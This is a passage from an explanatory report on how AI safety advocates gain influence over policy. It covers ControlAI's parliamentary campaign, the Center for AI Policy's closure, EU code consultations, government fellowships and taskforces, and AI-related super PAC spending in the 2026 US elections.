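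It helps to bring one demand to the meeting, with draft text. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what he could do about the problem, saying he could go home "very aware" and still not know. Many congressional staff asked Orpheus for draft legislation, but he had none. He had worked on a paper of more than 20 pages, and later wished he had brought a short bill and a one-page summary. An office may reject the whole idea over a detail in the text, so it is worth deciding beforehand which parts are negotiable. García Martínez gives the example of carbon pricing, where a campaigner who would accept either a tax or a trading scheme can win over people who would refuse one of them.

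Advocates disagree most about whether to mention extinction at the start. When ControlAI showed its campaign statement to MPs and staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word. More than 100 parliamentarians have since signed it. García Martínez shows people the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, with the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it, instead of asserting the risk on her own authority. She also argues that advocates who give different politicians different messages will lose their trust, because politicians talk to each other.

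Orpheus was more cautious and put loss of control in a longer list of dangers, though he later thought he should have emphasised it more. A narrower opening suits an office that wants to work on something specific, such as protection for whistleblowers. The message tests described earlier also suggest that extinction moves the public less than jobs or children do, but they may not predict how politicians respond to a 45-minute explanation. ControlAI's results show that an open approach can work with politicians who agree to a meeting, but not that it works better than a narrower one, because ControlAI did not try both.

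After the meeting, it helps to answer any questions the office asked and to admit what you don't know. Politeness is a poor sign of interest, since staff rarely tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. Orpheus paid more attention to people who sent him further questions, showed him drafts or introduced him to colleagues. They were a minority, but he thinks they accounted for most of what he achieved. By the end he knew perhaps four staff members who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill.

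Follow-up meetings matter because an office with dozens of other priorities will forget a single conversation, and the legislative subsidy only begins when the advocate has work to offer. But each follow-up takes time from a first meeting with somebody else. ControlAI mostly chose to meet new people. García Martínez held a little over 150 meetings up to February 2026, and 140 of them were introductions. This is a sensible way to collect names, but Hall and Deardorff's theory would suggest spending much more of that time on the strongest supporters.

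### ControlAI's campaign in the United Kingdom

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching parliamentarians in late 2024. It asked them to support a four-sentence statement that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, that specialised AI brings benefits, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The statement also includes a request that the government keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

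By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed. She says the first ten supporters were the hardest to get. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which it rose faster as supporters began introducing colleagues. In February 2026 there were more than 100. The most recent detailed count, in lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, is 125 on 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About three staff did the outreach. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

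These reports count meetings but not the emails ControlAI sent to get them, so outsiders can't work out how often a cold approach succeeded. They do count constituents' emails, of which British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000. By lgonza's estimate, those emails produced only five to ten signatures.

ControlAI also says that about 48.5% of the politicians it briefs sign afterwards, not counting those who already supported the campaign. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce fewer than 80 signatures, so about 45 of the 125 probably came from people who signed without a meeting or before one. The rise from one in three to nearly one in two may mean that the briefings got better, that early supporters made signing feel safer, or that introductions brought in people who were easier to persuade.

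lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and concludes that it was among the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. The authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare this conflict of interest. The comparison flatters ControlAI because it adds together three kinds of politician. About 46 of its supporters were MPs, or roughly 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, also gained about 35 MPs a year, though it has been working since 2020 on an issue that Parliament already took seriously. ControlAI's record still looks good for a small team with an unfamiliar subject.

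The campaign has since expanded abroad. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed a total of 279 lawmakers, along with more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In Canada, a single employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress over a similar period. ControlAI supplied nearly all of these figures itself. There is less independent coverage, but *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, as leading the push in London through ControlAI.

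### What a signature shows

A signature shows that a politician was willing to be publicly associated with the statement. It's stronger evidence than a friendly meeting because colleagues, journalists and voters can see it and ask about it. But a politician could sign without believing that AI is likely to kill everyone, because the sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, and the government had already promised what the signatories were demanding. ControlAI now also argues for a ban on superintelligence, but it can't count all 125 signatories as supporters of a ban because the statement doesn't mention one.

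Signing a public statement may commit a legislator to very little. The American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator lgonza could find who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI, and *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that he was unconvinced Congress needed to crack down on advanced models. He said that being scared was not enough reason to legislate, and that he would need to know which harm a law was meant to stop.

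A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* argued that getting 35 British MPs to sign a critical statement is neither very hard nor very useful, because plenty of MPs dislike AI in general.

Some signatories of ControlAI's campaign later took up the issue in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's input. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In helping Sobel, the campaign went beyond collecting names and supplied an ally with expertise and labour, as Hall and Deardorff describe. By early May the Commons had not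 considered the amendment, and few backbench amendments become law without the government's support.

Winning that support is the campaign's main difficulty, because ministers hear far more from companies. Using official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside the industry had 28 combined. The count leaves out meetings with special advisers and officials. ControlAI has also briefed the Prime Minister's office and, according to its *Campaign Statement* page, presented it with a full draft bill. The government has not yet introduced a bill.

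### The Center for AI Policy and proposals without advocates

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a nonprofit in Washington, started with detailed legislation. In 2024 it published a model bill that would have required developers of the most advanced systems to get a permit, and its staff took its proposals to congressional offices. In May 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that its usual donors had stopped funding it and that it would have to close unless it found more money within weeks. It closed that year.

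In a series of online posts under the name Mass_Driver, Green-Lowe explained what he thought had gone wrong. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that researchers had worked out many good policies, which he called "orphaned policies" because almost nobody was asking Congress to adopt them. In December 2024 he met with at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. He thought another paper would not have helped them, because they had not heard about the earlier ones.

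García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money and people, though she puts less weight on the ratio. One reader, from the French AI safety group CeSIA, replied that many more people agree about the risks than about the remedies, so making officials understand the danger might be more urgent than pressing for a particular policy. The reader also worried that every group was pushing its own idea and suggested that they coordinate. Someone who had tried to coordinate American advocates answered that it helped only a little, because the groups have different funders, principles and interests, and don't change their plans just because they know each other's.

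A bad advocate can make later ones less welcome, which is a reason for caution that Green-Lowe's ratio leaves out. Before going to Washington, Orpheus consulted between 10 and 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most thought talking to Congress was important and neglected, but one prominent person told him not to go. He came to think that this attitude had held the field back considerably.

CAIP's closure shows that it failed to convince donors, not that it failed to convince Congress. Congress did not pass its bill, but Congress passes few bills of any kind. The closure therefore doesn't settle whether CAIP's work was good, and neither does Green-Lowe's defence of it, which he wrote partly to raise money. CAIP and ControlAI also differed in too many ways for a fair comparison, including their country, policy demand and funding. When CAIP closed, congressional staff who had learned to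 call it with questions had to find somebody else. That loss of continuity matters because a group that advises on legislation may need to last for several two-year Congresses before one of its proposals has a chance.

### Formal consultation and the EU code of practice

Some official bodies invite comments from outsiders, including people with no contacts in government. The European Union did this for its code of practice on general-purpose AI, which tells developers of models such as those behind ChatGPT how they can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's legal duties apply to them either way. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from September 2024 to July 2025, and independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text.

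Nearly 1,000 participants registered, including companies, academics, civil society groups and rightsholders. They could attend plenary sessions, join working groups and send written comments on successive drafts. Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the groups. The AI Office said it held these because the code was addressed to the developers, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. Later, civil society groups and companies that build products on the models had workshops of their own.

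In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor corporate lobbying, complained that the developers had privileged access. A civil society group in an online meeting with hundreds of others might get to post a question and vote for other people's, while a developer could explain to the chairs at length why a clause would not work. The imbalance extended beyond the code. Corporate Europe Observatory had counted 97 meetings on AI in 2023 between senior Commission officials and outsiders, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

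The AI Office had a fair point, because a voluntary code achieves little if developers refuse to sign it, and developers know things about their models that nobody else does. But because they could refuse, developers also had leverage that no other participant had. Minutes help only if they are released early enough, and in enough detail, for others to answer the developers' arguments before the next draft.

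The published drafts show who gained and lost, but not why. In March 2025 the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess to a list they only had to consider, which disappointed civil rights groups. The final code kept loss of control among the risks developers must assess, along with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. AI safety groups therefore got much of what they wanted, even though developers had better access to the process. Their comments may have helped, but so may the fact that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists warning about loss of control, chaired one of the working groups.

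## Working from inside government

Some policy entrepreneurs take a job in government, usually for a year or two. There they can read a draft before ministers or legislators see it and suggest different wording, while outsiders have to ask for a meeting and hope that somebody acts on what they say.

### Fellows, temporary experts and political advisers

In a funded fellowship, a nonprofit or professional society chooses a specialist, pays them and helps them find a government office to work in. Fellows in Congress still count legally as temporary congressional employees, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship*. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, the fellowship is a very large legislative subsidy, about 160 hours of work a month, but the fellow takes instructions from the office.

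In a temporary expert appointment, a minister or agency hires an outsider for a fixed term to provide knowledge its permanent staff don't have. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, depends on such people. Tom Kalil, who spent 16 years in the White House under Presidents Clinton and Obama, explained how in Wiblin and Harris's *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (2019). DARPA's projects end after about four years, so roughly a quarter of its budget becomes available each year, and candidates for programme manager pitch the research they want to run. Anyone who wants DARPA to work on engineered pathogens should therefore look for a scientist willing to move to Washington for four years.

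Political advisers arrive with a politician and usually leave with them. Kalil got in this way. He volunteered for Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign in the summer of 1987, before many others wanted to. Dukakis lost, but in 1992 some of the people Kalil had worked for asked him to write position papers for Bill Clinton, and by the next year he was working in the White House, still in his twenties. He warns that this route depends heavily on luck. A more recent example is Dean Ball, who proposed the federal override of state AI laws mentioned earlier. He was senior policy adviser for AI in the Trump White House until August 2025, as he recounts in *What It's Like to Work at the White House*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

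### Tom Kalil's method

Kalil worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy during the Obama administration. The office advises the president but can give orders to almost no one, so he developed rules for getting other people to act. Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office* covers three of them.

Kalil starts by finding the person who "owns the paper", meaning the person who can act. Most government decisions take the form of a document, such as an executive order, a draft regulation, a budget request or a call for research proposals, and someone is drafting it. When people asked Kalil how he got lines into the State of the Union address, he said he had talked to the speechwriter. The hard part was getting to know the speechwriter beforehand. He thinks many newcomers waste months on workshops and reports because they never ask who would have to act on the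 results. *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, by Kalil, recommends writing a press release as if everything in it would come true, which forces the writer to name each organisation and what it agrees to do.

The next step is to write the document. Renaissance Philanthropy, which Kalil now runs, says a decision memo usually covers the background, why a decision is needed, the options, and the case for and against each. Suppose an adviser wants an agency to test whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. The memo might compare hiring testers, paying an outside laboratory and doing nothing. Whoever drafts it has a good deal of power, because a busy official will probably choose from the options in the memo.

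Finally, Kalil made it easy to say yes. He offered to draft an email for his boss to send, rather than asking his boss to win over a member of the cabinet. If an agency had no expert on a subject, he asked whether it had money to hire one. If it didn't, he asked whether it would provide a desk and a phone for someone who would work there at no cost to the agency. He also made sure that meetings ended with agreement on the next step, and then checked whether it had happened.

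These rules come from Kalil's account of his own successes, so they have the same weakness as other studies of successful entrepreneurs. He could also call people from the White House, which most people can't do. His organisation adds that modest effort achieves the most when a proposal doesn't provoke opposition from ideologues or entrenched interests. Binding rules for frontier developers provoke both, so the method probably works better for creating a testing team than for passing a licensing law.

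### The UK's AI taskforce and its successors

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its first progress report that its starting point in June 2023 was one frontier AI researcher among the roughly 1,500 civil servants in Britain's technology department. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally, had helped design the taskforce that spring, according to TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024). The government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines under another investor, Kate Bingham. Like that body, it would have a chair from outside government, dedicated money and the freedom to make decisions quickly. In June the government announced that Ian Hogarth, also an investor, would run it with an initial £100 million and report directly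 to the prime minister and the technology secretary (UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Hogarth had already argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to build extremely powerful AI. He now appealed on Twitter for safety researchers to work for the government, a call that *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest* passed on to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

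Clifford became the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit and led its negotiations, while Hogarth built the team. In 11 weeks he assembled researchers with, by his count, more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) put the figure at 150 years by the end of October. The team's members could do work that the department could not have done in the spring, though their years of experience are weak evidence of how good their tests were.

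Hogarth also brought in people who knew how the British state works. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had previously run the prime minister's domestic private office. Its advisory board included the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser, as well as the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The usual Treasury controls and conflict-of-interest rules still applied, so the taskforce moved quickly mostly because the prime minister backed it. AI companies had also agreed to give the team early access to their models, so the government could start testing without passing a law, which made the decision easy for ministers.

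The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour won the general election the following July and kept both the institute and its founders. Hogarth stayed on as chair. Eighteen days after the election, Clifford began leading a review of how AI could help the economy, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025).

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons technology committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also said the institute's work "won't change" (TechRadar, *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*). Hogarth, quoted by Sims in Security Matters magazine, said the focus had been on security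 from the start, and the membership of the original board gives his claim some support. But the government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (GovInsider, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*), which ruled out a main concern of civil rights groups. AI Now, a research institute critical of large technology companies, objected to the institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, arguing that frontier models have weaknesses that could endanger national security.

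The institute has since continued under another prime minister. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, and in September 2026 Andy Burnham's government appointed a new vice-chair, Jade Leung, who also advises a separate AI taskforce on security (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). A month later, ministers promised the institute another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

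No statute protected the institute. It most likely survived because it gave every government technical staff who could examine the models that worried ministers, and because it tied that work to national security, which neither party wanted to be seen cutting. Keeping Hogarth and Clifford must have helped. The industry also had little reason to attack a body that tests models but doesn't regulate them. The trade association techUK even asked for more money for it, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* called the increase a "welcome win". The institute's lack of regulatory power probably helped it last, but it also means the institute cannot stop anyone from releasing a model, which limits its value to people who want binding rules.

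### The Horizon fellowship

Horizon, a nonprofit in Washington, began as a programme of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's original call for applications offered training and a fully funded placement of six or twelve months in an executive agency, a congressional office or a think tank. The first class of 15 people, all working on AI or biosecurity, started in the summer of 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for them.

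In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that three senators leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows were at the defence, homeland security and state departments, on two congressional committees, and at think tanks such as RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

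One of critics' two main objections was that a private funder with strong views on AI was paying people who could help write the law on it, and voters had no say. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent. He wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from.

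The other objection was about Congress's limited attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a well-organised network worried about extinction would draw Congress away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress may get "one shot" at a technology before it moves on. On this argument, the fellows could do harm even if they were all honest and competent. If officials have time for one AI bill and all their specialists come from one school of thought, they may not realise that they could have chosen other priorities.

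Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and denied that money motivated it. Both pointed out that other organisations pay for technology fellows in Congress. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Zwetsloot also said that in an ideal world government would employ its own experts, partly so that corporate lobbying didn't overpower it. This last answer is the strongest, because without the fellows the same offices would have relied more on companies.

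The answer to the charge that applicants were screened for their views is weaker. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said they need not share any worldview. And a funder that has spent years paying for research on one set of risks may attract applicants worried about those risks even if it never asks what they believe. But Politico also proved less than its headline claimed. It showed that fellows had access, including seats in a closed Senate forum, but it didn't identify a clause that any of them had changed, and Congress never passed the licensing plan. The fellow in Senator Todd Young's office worked on biosecurity and, according to a spokesperson, had little to do with AI policy.

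Good motives may not prevent such a reaction. Ngo (2024), then working at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that outsiders judge a movement by how much power it is gathering because they cannot check its intentions. He suggested caring more about whether decision makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI, which would favour the open recruitment that Horizon says it practises. A later commenter thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to keep any prominent issue from becoming partisan in the United States. The attacks also came from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* linked Horizon to RAND, whose head once sat on Horizon's advisory board and told staff that RAND's work had informed the Biden administration's AI policy.

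Horizon has grown since then. In 2026 it offered placements in the executive branch, Congress and think tanks, and added a senior level for people with about 12 or more years' experience, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. A separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced people faster. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists the 2026 cohort's pay as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows.

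Outsiders still can't tell exactly who funds Horizon. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave 39% of that. Another 58% came through three institutions that pass on donors' money without having to name the donors, so the couple's share could be 39% or much more. Publishing the names would meet Skaggs's demand and do little harm to the programme.

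### What connections are worth

People who leave government take both knowledge and contacts with them, and economists have tried to measure which is worth more. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines lobbyists who once worked for a US senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses a contact in power but still knows the issues and how the Senate works, so any sudden fall in income should come from the lost contact.

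The lobbyists' revenue immediately fell by 24% on average, or about $180,000 a year for a typical former staffer, and stayed lower. The drop was larger when the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees, as we would expect if clients were paying for access.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2008 and counted lobbyists as connected to politicians whose campaigns they had donated to. When a politician moved from, say, a health committee to a defence committee, connected lobbyists tended to follow him to the new subject, whereas an expert in health policy would presumably keep working on health. But the study also found a group of experts whom even politicians of the opposite party listened to. Connections brought a more consistent financial reward than expertise did.

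Both studies cover commercial lobbyists, whose fees reflect what clients will pay for, not necessarily what changes a law. They still suggest that AI safety groups take a risk when they hire former staff for their contacts, because an election can wipe out much of the value of those contacts. Knowledge of how to test a model keeps its value better, and few people in government had it when Hogarth arrived.

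### What insiders give up

An insider usually has to stop campaigning. Hogarth could call for a slowdown in a newspaper in April 2023, but as chair he had to work within government policy and keep non-public information separate from his outside interests. Statecraft's founder says Kalil suggested interviewing officials when they left their posts because they were then free to speak. Kalil also tells insiders they can get more done by not taking credit. He is probably right, but not taking credit makes their influence very hard for anyone else to check, including the donors who pay for fellowships.

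Conflict-of-interest rules can be expensive. Under the terms in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic and three other companies at their June 2023 value, regardless of what they were worth at the time of sale. Anthropic's value has since risen enormously, so he may have given up a large gain. Clifford agreed not to make new AI investments while he advised the prime minister, and to stay out of investment decisions at his own firm until ten weeks after he finished. These rules cover financial interests, so they would not have satisfied most of Horizon's critics, who were worried about what the fellows and their funder believed, which divestment does not change.

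Insiders also depend on a patron. A fellow needs a funder and a host office, and an appointee needs their minister to stay in office. If the patron leaves, a successor can change the work without firing anyone.

The US AI Safety Institute's priorities changed under a new administration. The Commerce Department set it up in late 2023, after President Biden's executive order on AI, inside the agency that writes technical standards. Christiano, from the British advisory board, became its head of AI safety, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before release. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. In June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He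 told it to act as the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also told it to assess foreign rivals' AI and to resist burdensome regulation of American companies by other governments.

Testing for some of the worst dangers therefore continued, much as it did in Britain, but the people who had built the institute lost their say over its purpose. Supporters had seen this risk, and in 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to establish the institute in law. Congress did not pass the bill before the session ended, so Lutnick could change the institute's name and mission without a vote.

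## Campaign money as a route to access

Politicians need money to win elections, so donors may get meetings that other people don't. Ordinary records can't show whether donations are the reason, because donors mostly give to politicians who agree with them and might have met them anyway.

### Whether donors get better meetings

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) avoided this problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted US House representatives to co-sponsor a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 districts, it found about a dozen of its members who had given to political campaigns and were willing to visit their representative's office. It then emailed each office to ask for a 30-minute meeting with the representative or, failing that, a staffer.

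Only 64 offices, chosen at random, learned about the donations. Their email described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the email to the other 127 offices called them "local constituents". The requests were otherwise the same.

The wording had little effect on whether an office agreed to meet. About 48% of offices agreed when the visitors were described as donors and 43% when they were described as constituents, a gap that could easily be chance. But the wording had a large effect on who attended. The representative or chief of staff met the visitors in 8 of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5%) and in only 3 of the other 127 (2.4%). Including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff raises the figures to 19% and 5.5%. Differences this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. For representatives alone, the figures were 7.8% and 2.4%, which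 is weaker evidence because so few of them attended.

The experiment measured who attended the meeting, not how anyone voted, and the House never voted on the bill. Nine representatives co-sponsored it during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, but that is too few to reveal an effect. The experiment also doesn't show why senior people made time for donors. They may have hoped for a donation, wanted to stop one from going to an opponent, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the subject.

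Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that officials favoured donors (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). This only weakly contradicts the earlier result, because officials must by law answer a records request but can decline a meeting. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* argues that legislators favour people who offer electoral support or useful information, so donating is only one way to get a meeting.

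Super PACs offer a less direct route to access, because they are not allowed to give to candidates. A legislator can still hope that one will spend on their behalf, or fear that it will spend against them.

### The rival networks of 2026

Leading the Future, the super PAC network backed by Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue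 advertisements without disclosing its donors.

Public First wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, had set it up by December 2025, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). It too has an arm for each party. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, while Defending Our Values is aimed at conservatives. In one Florida district, Defending Our Values spent about $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

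In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit. According to WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) later reported that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised, or about $40 million. Anthropic doesn't allow the nonprofit to spend the company's money on elections, so it restricted the first gift to educating the public about AI policy. But a restricted gift can still free other donors' money for campaigning.

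We know less about who funds Public First than about who funds Leading the Future. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) lists $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Public First Action does not disclose its donors. Anthropic announced its own gift, and Carson says employees of other AI companies, including OpenAI, have also given, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

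The Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, started in June 2026 to counter industry groups such as Leading the Future. It wants stronger AI rules and has helped organise tech workers who share that aim. In *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, Curi (2026) reported that the group would spend $1.2 million against three candidates backed by Leading the Future, but did not say who funds the group. Like other super PACs, it has to name its donors in its filings, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors private.

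The two large networks disagree less than their spending suggests. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. Leading the Future even supports New York's RAISE Act in its final form, after the governor persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. The main dispute is over state laws. Leading the Future wants a national framework, while Public First has fought attempts to override the states. Carson accepts, however, that a comprehensive federal law could reasonably override them.

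### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act and pushed for the stricter version. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Semafor reported at the time that he was not close to being the frontrunner when Leading the Future began attacking him that November.

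Published figures for the race differ because they cover different spending. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, a total of roughly $23 million. Sledge's analysis of FEC records puts the two networks' spending at $21.3 million, perhaps because it leaves out costs that the groups include in their own totals. City & State (2026) gives about $18 million in support of Bores because it includes spending by a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire. The largest figure, more than $40 million, covers all outside spending in the race, including by groups with no particular interest in AI.

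On 23 June Micah Lasher won the eight-way primary and Bores came second. Leading the Future may have contributed to that result, but Lasher had also worked for Nadler and had his endorsement. Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* notes that the leading candidates rarely differed in their views. They largely agreed on AI too. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future's $8 million therefore did not prevent the nomination of a candidate who favours AI safety laws.

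Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI safety group Encode, argues that the attacks helped Bores. Bores was polling in single digits before they began, Calvin says, and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin opposes Leading the Future, but Semafor had made a similar point seven months earlier. It's hard to know how much of the rise came from voters' dislike of the attacks, because Bores' supporters were also spending about twice as much as Leading the Future. For the same reason, the race is weak evidence that spending by AI safety supporters works.

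Leading the Future also lost some support because of the race. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees strongly objected, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

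Leading the Future then held back. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had suggested that the biggest spending might still be to come, but by 26 October the network had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million. Campaign finance experts who spoke to Sledge think the industry realised how unpopular it had become. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, which could also explain why it held back.

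### Why win rates don't measure influence

Shortly after the general election on 3 November, NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, or 85%. Two races were still uncalled, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so the total could reach 43, or 90%. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races, or 59%. We can't tell from these rates how many results the money changed, so we can't conclude that Leading the Future was the more effective network.

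Many of Leading the Future's candidates were going to win anyway. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. We would expect 42 of the 48 to win even if the network's advertisements had no effect. These odds are hypothetical, but the network did favor likely winners. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that the network's choices include Republicans whom Trump had endorsed for Senate seats in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

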